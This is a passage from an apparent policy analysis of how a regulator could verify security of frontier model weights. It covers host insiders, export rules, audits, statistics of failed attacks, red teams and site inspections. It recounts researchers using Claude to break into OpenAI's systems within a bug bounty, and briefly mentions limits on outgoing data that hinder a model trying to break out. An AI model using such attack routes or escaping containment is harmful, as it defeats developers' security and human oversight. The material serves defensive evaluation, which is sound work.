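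Karnofsky is right that a host's staff can be insiders, and a licence should treat them as such. But that point is a poor defence of Anthropic's policy, because the policy excluded the insiders with the most access. Habryka's reading also seems closer to what an ordinary reader would have understood.

It is harder to tell whether a host's employees could take the weights. Amazon designed its Nitro machines so that its own administrators have no way to read customers' data, and in 2023 the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. This is good evidence that a lone administrator could not take the weights through software, but weaker evidence that a team could not take them if it had physical possession of the machine and a manager's permission to keep it. Habryka reads an Anthropic paper recommending stronger protections for data centres as a sign that current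 hosts lack them. That is plausible, but the paper does not show what Anthropic's hosts had installed.

Outsiders could settle much of this without publishing anything sensitive. The policy Habryka quotes required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. An independent reviewer could therefore read that document and count the people at each host who have access to the machines. Testers could then try to extract dummy weights from a working rack, first with a technician's access and then with whatever help a senior manager could order.

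The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for an outside review roughly once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, so it would not answer the question. The policy also makes one of Anthropic's own senior officials responsible for checking major contracts, including deployment partnerships, against it.

### The Diffusion Rule's conditions for data centres

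For a short time, American law made data centre operators responsible for security, at least on paper. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, just before the Biden administration ended. The rule required licences for exporting advanced chips almost anywhere. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also controlled the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, starting with those trained using 10^26 operations or more. The hypothetical applicant's model, at 1.2 × 10^26, would have exceeded that threshold.

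A data centre operator could apply for a general authorisation instead of many separate licences. American companies and some from allied countries could get one that covered data centres in most of the world, while other companies could get one for specified locations. The official notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* explains that the applicant for a location-specific authorisation had to be the operator that owned the computing capacity, which in the invented case would be the host.

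BIS required operators to have either a credible plan to meet established standards for physical, cyber and personnel security or a record of having met them. Operators also had to be free of ties to certain foreign military bodies. The list of application documents, reproduced on the regulatory website CustomsMobile, resembles the duty table above. Applicants had to submit a description of their network, a plan to limit equipment of Chinese origin, and plans for cybersecurity, logging, personnel and incidents. Cloud providers also had to explain how they managed their tenants' access.

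None of this was really tested. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives the general compliance date as 15 May 2025 and the date for the baseline security duties as 15 January 2026. On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, but the text stayed in the regulations. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule for review that would have rescinded parts of the framework, then withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reports that in May 2026 GAO found that the 2025 announcement was itself a rule, which the government should have submitted to Congress.

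The formal rescission came on 19 November 2026 with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which is in force although BIS is still taking comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule abolishes the separate export category for model weights. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power (the threshold is about 760 H100 chips' worth) to companies based in China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau. Data centres already supplying such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

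The new requirement makes hosts investigate who their customers are, but it would do little to stop a technician from stealing a legitimate customer's weights. BIS created an older authorisation for data centres in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule later amended it. That authorisation may continue in its earlier form, since Pillsbury expected that formally rescinding the rule could restore the previous regulations.

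### Who should hold the licence

The reviewer could license the developer alone, license the developer and the host separately, or issue a joint licence. To compare these options, suppose a foreign intelligence service recruits one of the host's technicians, who has a pass to the data hall and is allowed to replace failed parts. The host was short of staff and never finished the technician's background check.

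If only the developer is licensed, it answers for the host's mistakes as well as its own, so it has good reason to demand vetting records and a right to inspect. But it has to obtain these by contract, and a small developer that urgently needs chips has little bargaining power against a large host. It might never learn that the host failed to vet a technician. The reviewer could suspend the developer's licence but would have no direct power over the host.

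*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes one licence for training runs above 10^25 operations and another for cloud providers and data centres with more than 10^17 operations a second, roughly 100 H100 chips. The second licence would use hardware tracking and customer checks to prevent unregulated AI development, but a regulator could add weight security to it. Inspectors could then read the host's personnel files and find a missing background check before training started. They would be less likely to catch a technician who passed the check and was later recruited by an attacker. The best remaining clue might be a repair that began before the fault. Even with accurate records, two separately licensed companies could miss this if they never compared them.

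Under a joint licence, both companies would sign the duty table. The host would be responsible for the background check and the applicant for comparing the records, and the reviewer could stop the run if either failed. Of the three options, this protects best against the recruited technician, but it takes longer to negotiate. A developer that changed hosts would need a new licence, and a host with hundreds of customers may not want to sign one for each customer's training run. The reviewer could reduce the work by approving the hall separately, so that the joint licence covers only what is specific to the run.

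All three designs are weak if the host's management or government orders the theft, because the people who vet the technicians and keep the door records would then be working for the thief. The applicant would need protections that the host cannot switch off by itself. The applicant could hold the keys, store copies of the records elsewhere, and require one employee from each company to be present whenever anyone opens a rack.

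## What an independent auditor's attestation can establish

A small international body could not check every door record, vetting file and firmware log that the invented applicant and its host would produce, so it would rely partly on attestations, which are signed statements by independent security auditors about the controls at a site. Companies already buy many of these statements, mostly to reassure customers. Their value to a reviewer depends on exactly what the auditor was willing to sign.

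### Design, operation and resistance

Suppose the applicant requires two people to approve any copying of the weights. An auditor could sign a statement about the rule's design, namely that nobody acting alone can copy the weights if the rule works as intended. A statement about operation would be that staff followed the rule from January to June. A statement about resistance would be that the rule and the applicant's other defences would stop an attacker in RAND's class OC4, which covers the routine operations of the most capable states.

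An auditor can judge the design of a two-person approval rule by reading documents and checking the software's settings on one day, but needs months of records to judge whether the rule is followed. Judging whether it would stop an attacker is much harder, because the attacker will look for whatever the rule leaves out. A foreign intelligence service might recruit both approvers, or copy the weights from a backup that the rule doesn't cover. The rule could work perfectly every day for a year without showing whether it would stop either attack.

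### What existing schemes offer

SOC 2 is a type of report defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of a company's controls at a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also judges whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three and 12 months. The company writes the description of the system that the auditor examines.

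An ISO 27001 certificate means a company has a working process for managing its security risks. It lasts three years, with lighter audits in between. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, and it can leave out controls on the standard's list if it justifies the omission.

FedRAMP traditionally relies on accredited assessors, whom the cloud provider hires and pays. They check the service against a long government list of controls and try to break into it. The break-in attempt provides some evidence of how well the service resists attack, but a few weeks of testing by a commercial team is a poor simulation of a year-long OC4 operation.

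The Pentagon's scheme, CMMC, replaced a system in which contractors vouched for themselves. Many contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information now need an outside assessor to check 110 requirements every three years. A contractor with 80% of the points can get a conditional certificate if its remaining gaps are of a permitted kind, but it must close them within 180 days. The top level adds 24 requirements meant to counter patient, well-resourced attackers such as states, and the Pentagon's own assessors check those. Even their certification establishes only that the contractor meets the requirements and doesn't guarantee that it could keep a state out.

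Auditors have good reasons not to make that promise. The accountants' rules let them give an opinion only against criteria that allow reasonably consistent measurement, and RAND's "likely to thwart" is too vague for that. An auditor who signed such a statement could also be blamed for a theft that used a method nobody had heard of.

Some product certifications cover resistance to attack. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme, laboratories attack products such as smart-card chips. They rate each attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs, and at the highest grade they conclude that the chip resists attackers with "high" potential. A data hall is harder to test this way than a small chip with a fixed design, because it has guards, technicians and software that changes every week.

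For a data hall, the reviewer could ask for an estimate instead of a guarantee. The auditor would go through RAND's nine categories of attack, describe the evidence for each, and estimate the chance that an OC4 operation would succeed. The estimates would be rough, but the reviewer could compare two auditors' figures and ask why they differed. The people who reviewed security at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly found both companies highly vulnerable to state hackers. Their job was easier, because a single open route is enough to show that a company is vulnerable.

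### Reading an attestation

Suppose the invented applicant submits a SOC 2 Type 2 report with a favourable opinion as part of its evidence for SL3. The reviewer should look past the opinion to the details:

| Detail | What the invented report contains | What the reviewer should request |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The applicant's offices and customer service, but not the training hall | An audit of the hall, including the host's staff |
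| Dates | January to June 2026 | A new audit before training starts in September 2027, and a list of changes since June 2026 |
| Sampling | 25 of 5,000 approvals to access weights | A software check of all 5,000 |
| Exceptions | One former employee's account stayed active for nine days | Records of what the account did, and a check of every other leaver |
| Access | Video calls, and screenshots the applicant selected | Visits, and records that the auditor selects |
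| Payment | The applicant chose the auditor, which also sold it security advice | A different auditor |

The reviewer needs to check the report's scope especially carefully when an applicant rents its data hall. A SOC 2 report can exclude a supplier's controls, so the auditor may have assumed that the host vets its technicians. If the applicant inherits controls from an approved host, the reviewer also needs the host's report.

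Sampling is adequate for ordinary business controls but poor at finding rare failures. If a control fails in a fraction f of cases and the auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding no failure is about (1 − f)ⁿ. If 50 of the 5,000 approvals were faulty, a failure rate of 1%, an auditor who checked 25 would have a 0.99²⁵, or 78%, chance of missing them all. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 checks. If the only faulty approval was one made by a thief, a sample of 25 would have a 0.5% chance of including it. Software can compare all 5,000 approvals with the access records in minutes, so the auditor has little reason to sample them.

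In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who runs the audit firm Schellman, tests an auditor's independence by asking whether it helped design the controls, because it would then be assessing its own work. Desai also wants auditors to explain their methods, be free to report bad findings and have others review the quality of their work. This advice is sound, although Schellman sells accredited audits and would profit from such rules.

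### How attestations fail

The best-measured certification failures come from the payment card industry. Online shops that take cards must meet the industry's security standard, and many must pass regular scans by approved companies. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built an imitation shop called BuggyCart, with 35 security flaws they could switch on and off, and bought scans of it as a merchant would. None of the six scanners they tested fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and scanning companies certified the shop while it still had serious flaws.

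The researchers also wrote a simple scanner, ran it on 1,203 real shopping websites, and found that 86% had at least one violation for which they should have lost their compliant status. These scans are cheap and automated, so the figures don't predict how a team of specialists would do in a data hall, but they show that an industry can issue certificates for years without checking whether its testers find planted flaws. A reviewer of training runs could copy the method by having the applicant plant a few harmless faults before an audit and counting how many the auditor reports.

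More expensive evaluations can fail too. Roche (2024) showed in *EUCLEAK* that someone with physical access could extract secret keys from certain Infineon security chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level, even though the evaluating laboratories were looking for this general kind of attack. This should make a reviewer cautious about any statement that a system resists attack, however skilled the person who signs it.

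An applicant can also deceive a competent auditor. In December 2025, American prosecutors charged a former product manager at a government contractor with obstructing outside assessors of a cloud service. They alleged that the manager hid the fact that controls were missing and told colleagues to conceal the system's true state during demonstrations. Auditors who choose which records to examine and log in to the system themselves are harder to mislead in this way than auditors who watch a demonstration.

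The overseers may have too few people to notice any of this. Mitch and colleagues found that compliance regimes work less well and leave more security gaps when they lack basics such as staff and expertise. FedRAMP built up a backlog of cloud services awaiting approval, and the office that enforces American health privacy rules lost investigators while its caseload grew. In 2024 a government inspector general found that this office's audits had covered only eight of 180 requirements, and that none of the eight concerned physical or technical safeguards.

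Still, outside assessment is usually better than a company's word. MORSECORP, an American defence contractor, gave itself a security score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. In 2022 a consultant told the company that its true score was −142. The company did not correct the figure until the following year, after the government had subpoenaed it, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case. The consultant's score was right, but the government did not receive it, so an auditor should send its findings directly to the reviewer at the same time as it sends them to the applicant.

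### Who can judge defences against a state

Ordinary auditors can check whether vetting files are complete or whether departing staff lost their accounts. Only people who know how OC4 operations work can judge whether OC4 attackers would succeed, and most of those people work or have worked for intelligence agencies.

Auditors also have no settled method to follow. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh among security priorities by importance, and specifications for top-tier red-team exercises second by cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work at Irregular, which sells both auditing and red-teaming, and two of the three own shares in it. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations, and RAND gave its peer reviewers this disclosure before they began.

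That is a decent way to handle a conflict of interest in research, but the conflict is harder to manage in an audit, because a specialist firm may have only a handful of possible clients. If one AI company provides a third of its income, a damaging report could cost the firm that income and make other developers wary of hiring it. The firm may also have advised the applicant on the defences it must judge. Excluding every firm with such ties might leave no competent auditors.

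Intelligence agencies don't depend on the applicant for business, and they know about attacks that never became public. Mitch and colleagues compare three compliance regimes for AI security and judge that only the government-enforced one would defend against nation-states. That regime would include break-in tests by the government as well as audits and inspections. The other two would rely on periodic audits by outside assessors.

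An agency that defends its own country's systems may also break into other countries' systems, which gives it a reason to keep quiet about flaws it finds useful. In 2013, press reports based on leaked documents indicated that the NSA had planted a weakness in a random number generator that the American standards agency had approved. The standards agency withdrew its approval the following year. If the NSA vouched for an American applicant's defences, China would have reason to doubt it, and Americans would have the same reason to doubt a Chinese agency.

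Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of an intelligence agency, approves private companies to test the government's own systems. An international reviewer could go further and require two specialist firms, each approved by a different state, to sign the opinion on resistance. If the applicant's government refused to let the foreign firm in, the reviewer should record that only one side had assessed the defences, and a treaty partner could decide how much to rely on that assessment.

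Someone at the applicant also has to act on the findings. Internal auditors usually do this in banks and other regulated firms, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of 12 AI companies 0% for involving them. The scores are based on published policies, so some of the seven may have internal auditors they didn't mention.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

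The strongest evidence for changing auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, though the true figures were usually higher.

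For about half the plants, the experimenters assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their reports were accurate. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. The plants also polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one helped. Resistance to spies is also harder to remeasure than pollution, but a second auditor can recheck records, settings and door logs, so a reviewer could adopt the whole package for those.

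The reviewer would choose the auditor from an approved list and pay it from application fees. Because there are so few specialists, the reviewer might have only two or three options, but the applicant could at least no longer dismiss an auditor it disliked.

Rotating auditors limits the time each one has to grow comfortable with a client. It also loses knowledge, since a new team may need months to understand a data hall. A reasonable compromise would be to change the lead auditor every few years and the whole firm less often, as financial regulators in some countries require.

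Repeat audits by another firm catch mistakes as well as favouritism. If each of two auditors has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. But auditors with similar training who follow the same checklist make similar mistakes. The 80 or so evaluations of Infineon's chips therefore gave fewer than 80 independent chances to find the flaw. The second firm should work without seeing the first firm's report and be free to choose its own methods.

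Liability can deter auditors from being lenient. Suppose an auditor expects $2 million in future profit from a satisfied client. If the reviewer orders a repeat audit in one case out of four, and the second firm detects leniency half the time, a lenient auditor has a one-in-eight chance of being caught, so the penalty must exceed $16 million to outweigh the gain. Many specialist firms could not pay that, and audit contracts often cap damages far lower. Removal from the approved list may deter a small firm more than a fine it can't pay. Auditors should be liable only for careless or dishonest work, because none would sign if they had to pay for every successful theft.

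### The auditors the White House accord requires

Six American companies have promised to hire outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The accord had no deadlines at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies accepted in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

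The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that they set no completion date for the audits. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The accord also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, which is the "loophole" in the headline of Desai's article. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls as its auditor. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, but the administration announced no way to enforce it. It was considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

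The commitments, as Duball describes them, don't require companies to protect model weights. The controls are meant to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to keep them from hacking into other systems. Some of the same equipment could also protect weights, since a strict limit on outgoing data hinders both a model trying to break out and a thief trying to copy it. But a company could meet these aims without vetting technicians or shielding walls. The companies will write the minimum standards themselves, so any of them could add weight security by 31 January.

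An auditor's report under the accord would therefore do little to support the hypothetical applicant's case for SL4 unless the audit contract covered the training hall, its staff and theft by states. The reviewer could ask for the contract before reading the report.

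## Judging security by test results and incidents

An auditor who predicts that a site would stop spies may be wrong, so a reviewer can also ask what happened when somebody attacked it. This is called outcome evidence, and it appeals to reviewers because they can learn whether the defences held without seeing how the defences work. If a hired team spent three months trying to steal a file of dummy weights from the invented applicant and failed, the reviewer would have some evidence that the applicant's security works.

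An applicant cannot do well in a security test through good paperwork, but it can still make weak defences look strong if it chooses the testers, the rules and which results to submit.

### Red-team exercises

In a red-team exercise, a system's owner authorises people to attack it. To test the protection of weights, the applicant could plant a decoy on the same machines as the real weights, under the same access rules. In the invented case, the decoy would be 2 terabytes of random numbers. The testers would win by getting an agreed part of it out of the hall.

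If the testers succeed, the reviewer knows that a route to the weights existed that day, but if they fail, the reviewer knows only that this team did not find one with the time, money and permissions it had. The applicant can make failure more likely by hiring beginners, allowing them two weeks, forbidding them to approach employees or the host, warning the guards, or protecting the decoy better than the real weights.

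The length of a red-team exercise matters. In 2023 a CISA red team broke into another federal agency without warning its defenders, who did not notice for five months. The reviewer should therefore set the length of the exercise. The reviewer should also approve the list of forbidden methods and see the testers' report before the applicant edits it.

### Armed mock attacks at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock attacks at each nuclear power plant at least once every three years. Attackers with laser-equipped weapons try to reach and "destroy" a set of equipment whose loss could damage the reactor, while the plant's guards try to stop them. The commission bases the attacking force on its design basis threat.

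Mock attacks on nuclear plants test guards, fences and alarms together, which a document review cannot do. But the operator knows the date weeks ahead, partly because a second shift has to guard the real plant during the exercise. GAO reported in 2003 that plants had used more guards in the exercises than on a normal day. It also found that the mock attackers had no training in terrorist tactics and that some carried rubber guns.

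The Department of Energy's inspector general found that guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, had seen computer simulations of the attacks planned for a June 2003 exercise before it took place. The inspector general called the exercise's results "tainted and unreliable".

A reviewer could reduce these problems at the applicant's data hall by drawing the guards at random from the normal roster and keeping the attack plans secret. Even if the guards won a fair test, the result would show only that they can defeat a raid of that size, not that they can stop a spy who works for the host as a technician and already has a pass.

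### Threat-led tests of banks

Financial regulators have developed a longer and stealthier kind of test. The Bank of England started its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a common European framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, EU law has required the financial firms that regulators select to undergo a threat-led test roughly every three years.

Specialists first study which criminal groups or states would attack the bank and how. A red team then imitates them against the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so its defenders respond as they would to a real intrusion. If the red team gets stuck, those few people can give it a "leg-up", such as a password, so that the test also covers the defences further in. Afterwards the red team and the defenders review the test together.

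The regulator certifies that the bank carried out the test properly, but does not pass or fail the bank. This encourages candour, because a bank that feared losing its licence over a bad result would have more reason to hide weaknesses. A licensing body would lose some of that candour, since it has to decide whether the defences are good enough. To limit that loss, it could refuse permission only for weaknesses the applicant had failed to fix and retest.

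A bank can make its test results look better by excluding its weakest systems, refusing to give the testers leg-ups or secretly warning the defenders. The invented applicant could also exclude the host, which controls the building, though EU rules allow banks to include their technology suppliers. A twelve-week test is still less than a quarter of the year that RAND allows for an OC4 operation.

### What a run of failed attacks proves

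Suppose testers make n independent attempts to steal the decoy and all fail. The true chance of success per attempt, p, could still be well above zero, because even a weak defence can stop every attempt by chance. The probability of n straight failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would make this probability less than 5%, which gives an upper bound on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

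The last column of the table applies the bound to a year in which real attackers with the same chance of success make ten attempts:

| Failed attempts in a row | 95% upper bound on success per attempt | Chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 9.5% |

Even if ten test attacks in a row fail, theft within the year could still be nearly certain. The testers would have to fail about 580 times in a row to bring the figure in the last column down to 5%.

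The attempts also have to be independent. If three teams make ten attempts each, but each team repeats one idea, the applicant has in effect faced three attempts, and the upper bound is 63% rather than 9.5%.

An applicant can also produce a clean record by discarding bad results. If each attack on its hall has a 20% chance of success, a series of ten attacks has about an 11% chance of ending without a theft. An applicant that commissioned five such series and submitted only the best one would have about a 43% chance of showing a perfect record. The reviewer should therefore require the applicant to register every test before it begins and report every result, including those from before a repair.

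### Why the bound does not cover states

The calculation assumes that future attackers resemble the testers. A state-level attacker can do everything the testers can, and can also use secret software flaws, plant an employee over several years or intercept a delivery of hardware. Its chance of success is therefore at least as high as theirs. If the testers get in, a state probably can too, but if they fail, the reviewer cannot infer how likely a state is to fail.

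AI has made it much cheaper to run many attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs against Zero Energy had a median cost of $168. At that price, 300 attempts would cost about $50,000, and the applicant could repeat them after every major change to its systems. But 300 runs of one model may all miss the same weaknesses, so the reviewer should ask for tests by several models and occasionally by human teams.

AI testers may also come closer to a state's skill with software than a commercial team could a few years ago. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) reports a claim that, if true, would narrow this gap in skill. But AI testers still can't recruit insiders or tamper with hardware, and states can use AI too.

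The best available remedy is to give the testers what a state might have obtained, such as a technician's pass, an administrator's password and the design documents. The reviewer would then assume that the state gets that far, and measure only its chance of getting from there to the weights. Thirty failed attempts from that starting point would be much better evidence than 30 from the public internet, but they would not cover any kind of access that nobody thought to give the testers.

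### Bug bounties and the Hacktron break-in

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find and report security flaws under published rules. This brings in many more people than a company could hire, but nobody knows how many of them tried seriously and failed. Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, reports that OpenAI's security bounty had paid for 417 flaws, with an average payment of about $591 in the latest three months. The number of flaws found can depend on how many people are looking and whether the rewards are worth their trouble, as well as on how good the software is.

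The company can reduce the number of bug reports by excluding its weakest systems, paying little or inviting only a few researchers. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne* (2026), Anthropic's bounty was private until 7 May 2026, so an increase in reports since then would not show that its security had deteriorated. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* announces higher rewards and temporary bonuses for certain categories of flaw, which direct researchers' attention to those categories.

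In the summer of 2026, three researchers at Hacktron broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes Hacktron as a small firm in India. Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that the researchers were working under OpenAI's bounty programme. They published their account in September.

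Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes Hacktron's statement that it took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts on 25 July by combining two critical flaws. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* adds that the researchers entered a discussion forum and learned where OpenAI kept its source code. Hacktron said it reached the code less than 72 hours after its first discovery.

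Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, reports that one employee's account gave access to OpenAI's internal code repository. Sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that the repository held the company's "algorithmic secrets". Deutscher dates the break-in to June, a month earlier than Hacktron does. None of these reports mentions access to model weights.

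That does not show that the weights were safe. Hacktron reported the problem about three hours after compromising the forum and then used the employee's account to see how far the access went. A thief would have kept going, and nobody has published a test of how much further one could have got.

The break-in is stronger evidence about the security of the code. Three specialists spent three days on it, which is no more effort than RAND allows an OC2 attacker, a lone professional with several weeks. Attackers far weaker than a state could therefore have reached OpenAI's algorithmic secrets. The Ukrainian report *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security firm Gray Swan, as saying that anyone could do this with tools costing $200 a month. "Anyone" seems too strong, since the three researchers find flaws for a living.

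Deutscher also describes how quickly a reassuring test result can become outdated. Using one version of Claude, Hacktron successfully attacked its own copy of the forum software but failed against OpenAI's real forum. The next day Anthropic released a stronger version, and the attack succeeded. A tester who stopped on the first day could have truthfully reported that the forum's defences held.

OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report and, according to Сизов, paid Hacktron $6,500. Abdullahi's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* describes a much higher maximum reward, but a foreign intelligence service would probably have valued the access at far more than either sum. To make a bounty provide evidence about weight security, a reviewer could require a large public reward for retrieving part of the decoy. If nobody claimed it, the reviewer would at least know that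 skilled people had a reason to try.

### How quickly defenders notice

Even a successful intruder needs time, so the speed of detection is another useful result. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates intrusions, reported that in 2024 the median intruder was inside a victim's systems for 11 days before anyone noticed. This median leaves out intrusions that were never noticed, including those by the most skilful spies.

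Limiting the rate of outgoing data gives defenders more time to detect a theft. At 1 megabit a second, a thief needs 46 days to send out the invented applicant's compressed weights. Suppose defenders have the same chance of noticing the thief each day. If their median detection time is 11 days, the thief has about a 5% chance of finishing unnoticed. If the median is five months, the chance is about 81%. At 10 gigabits a second, the theft takes seven minutes, and defenders with either median would be unlikely to notice in time.

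An applicant can make its figures look better by measuring time from the first alarm instead of the first entry, or by testing its staff with easily spotted intrusions. The reviewer can avoid both problems by using red-team exercises in which the testers record when they got in and the defenders don't know a test is under way. The reviewer should also count intrusions that nobody noticed, because leaving them out makes the average look better the more often the defenders fail.

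OpenAI responded quickly to Hacktron, but Deutscher measures the response time from the researchers' report. For a licensing decision, it would matter more whether OpenAI's own alarms had gone off before that report arrived.

### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. These reviews mix outcome evidence with opinion. Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of them. According to Faisal, Anthropic said that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) says that RAND wrote the standard but does not name the reviewers. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

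Outside assessors can examine systems that face the internet, read a company's published policies, study its suppliers and interview former employees. They may find an open route into the company's systems, or an admission that it has no defence against some attackers. They can't see whether two people actually approve each copy of the weights, how fast data can leave the building or whether anyone responds to the alarms. An outside assessment can therefore give much stronger evidence that a company is below a high security level than that it has reached a middle one.

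That makes the broad conclusion about Anthropic credible. In its August risk report, Anthropic itself put states with novel attacks outside the scope of its defences, so the assessors could conclude without inside access that it fell short of SL4. Outsiders have a much harder time judging whether Anthropic is at SL3 or just below it. They might miss an effective control because the company keeps it secret, or give credit for one that exists only on paper. Anthropic's complaint about access is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, but it does not show that the true rating is higher.

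OpenAI has made no comparable admission in the coverage of the ratings, but Hacktron's break-in showed that at least OpenAI's code was poorly protected in July. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the law should require the companies to do more.

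In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta reports Rosen's view that the companies would benefit from the government's classified threat assessments. An outside assessor without those assessments would also be at a disadvantage, because it would be rating defences against attackers whose methods it didn't know. An international reviewer should ask anyone who offers such a rating which systems they entered, when, and with whose help, and should investigate further if the rating was made entirely from outside.

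### What the absence of known thefts shows

Applicants may also point to the industry's record. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by experts from many countries led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, stated that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. Coverage of the December 2026 ratings, which is all about the danger of such a theft, does not report one either. Some weights have leaked, but mainly through people who had received a copy from the developer.

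RAND's 2024 report points out that skilled intrusions often go undetected for years. In 2014, for example, intruders whom American officials later linked to China entered the Starwood hotel chain's reservation system, and Starwood's new owner, Marriott, didn't find them until 2018. Frontier models have been valuable enough to attract such an operation for only a few years. A theft in 2024 that stayed hidden as long as the Starwood intrusion would come to light in 2028.

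The absence of reported thefts is stronger evidence that none has happened when thefts are more likely to become public. Let t be the chance, before looking at the record, that a theft has happened, and d the chance that the public would know about it by now. If nobody has reported a theft, the chance that one happened anyway is t(1 − d) / (1 − td). Suppose t is 50%. If nine in ten thefts become public, the chance falls to 9%. If only one in ten does, it falls only to 47%.

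The clean record is decent evidence that criminals have rarely succeeded, because criminals who stole weights would probably try to sell them, publish them or blackmail the developer, and any of these would be likely to expose the theft. A state could run a stolen model secretly in its own data centres and would want the developer to keep believing its defences had worked, so the record is very weak evidence about states. The reviewer has asked the invented applicant for SL4 because of the threat from states.

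Companies may also know more than they publish. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of the company's AI designs. OpenAI had told its employees and board but not the public. Licence applicants should therefore have to disclose every serious intrusion confidentially, including those in which nobody took weights.

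If the invented applicant reports no intrusions, the reviewer should ask how hard it looked. An applicant that deletes its access records after 90 days could honestly report no intrusions because it no longer has any record of a thief who left four months ago. The reviewer could ask how many alarms staff investigated and how far back they can search the records, then have an outside team search those records for intruders the applicant missed.

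## What inspectors can verify at a training site

The hypothetical applicant can send the reviewer its test results and access records, but someone has to visit the hall to check whether its cable map is accurate. Inspectors can establish physical facts, such as where the walls and cables run, with considerable confidence, but have much more trouble establishing what staff do with their access when no inspector is watching.

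Suppose four inspectors spend three days at the hall in July 2027, after the host has finished the building work and before training starts in September. Escorts from the applicant and the host stay with them throughout. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors in nuclear arms control have worked under escort for decades.

### Walking through the site

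The inspectors begin by comparing the building with its declared design. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this at nuclear plants, including during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. In the hall, the inspectors measure the rooms, compare the total with the outside dimensions, and look for openings that the drawings leave out, such as a duct or a door into another tenant's space. They can be almost certain about rooms and doors, but less certain about the shielding because it is inside finished walls. To judge the shielding, they would have to visit while the walls were open or measure how much signal gets through.

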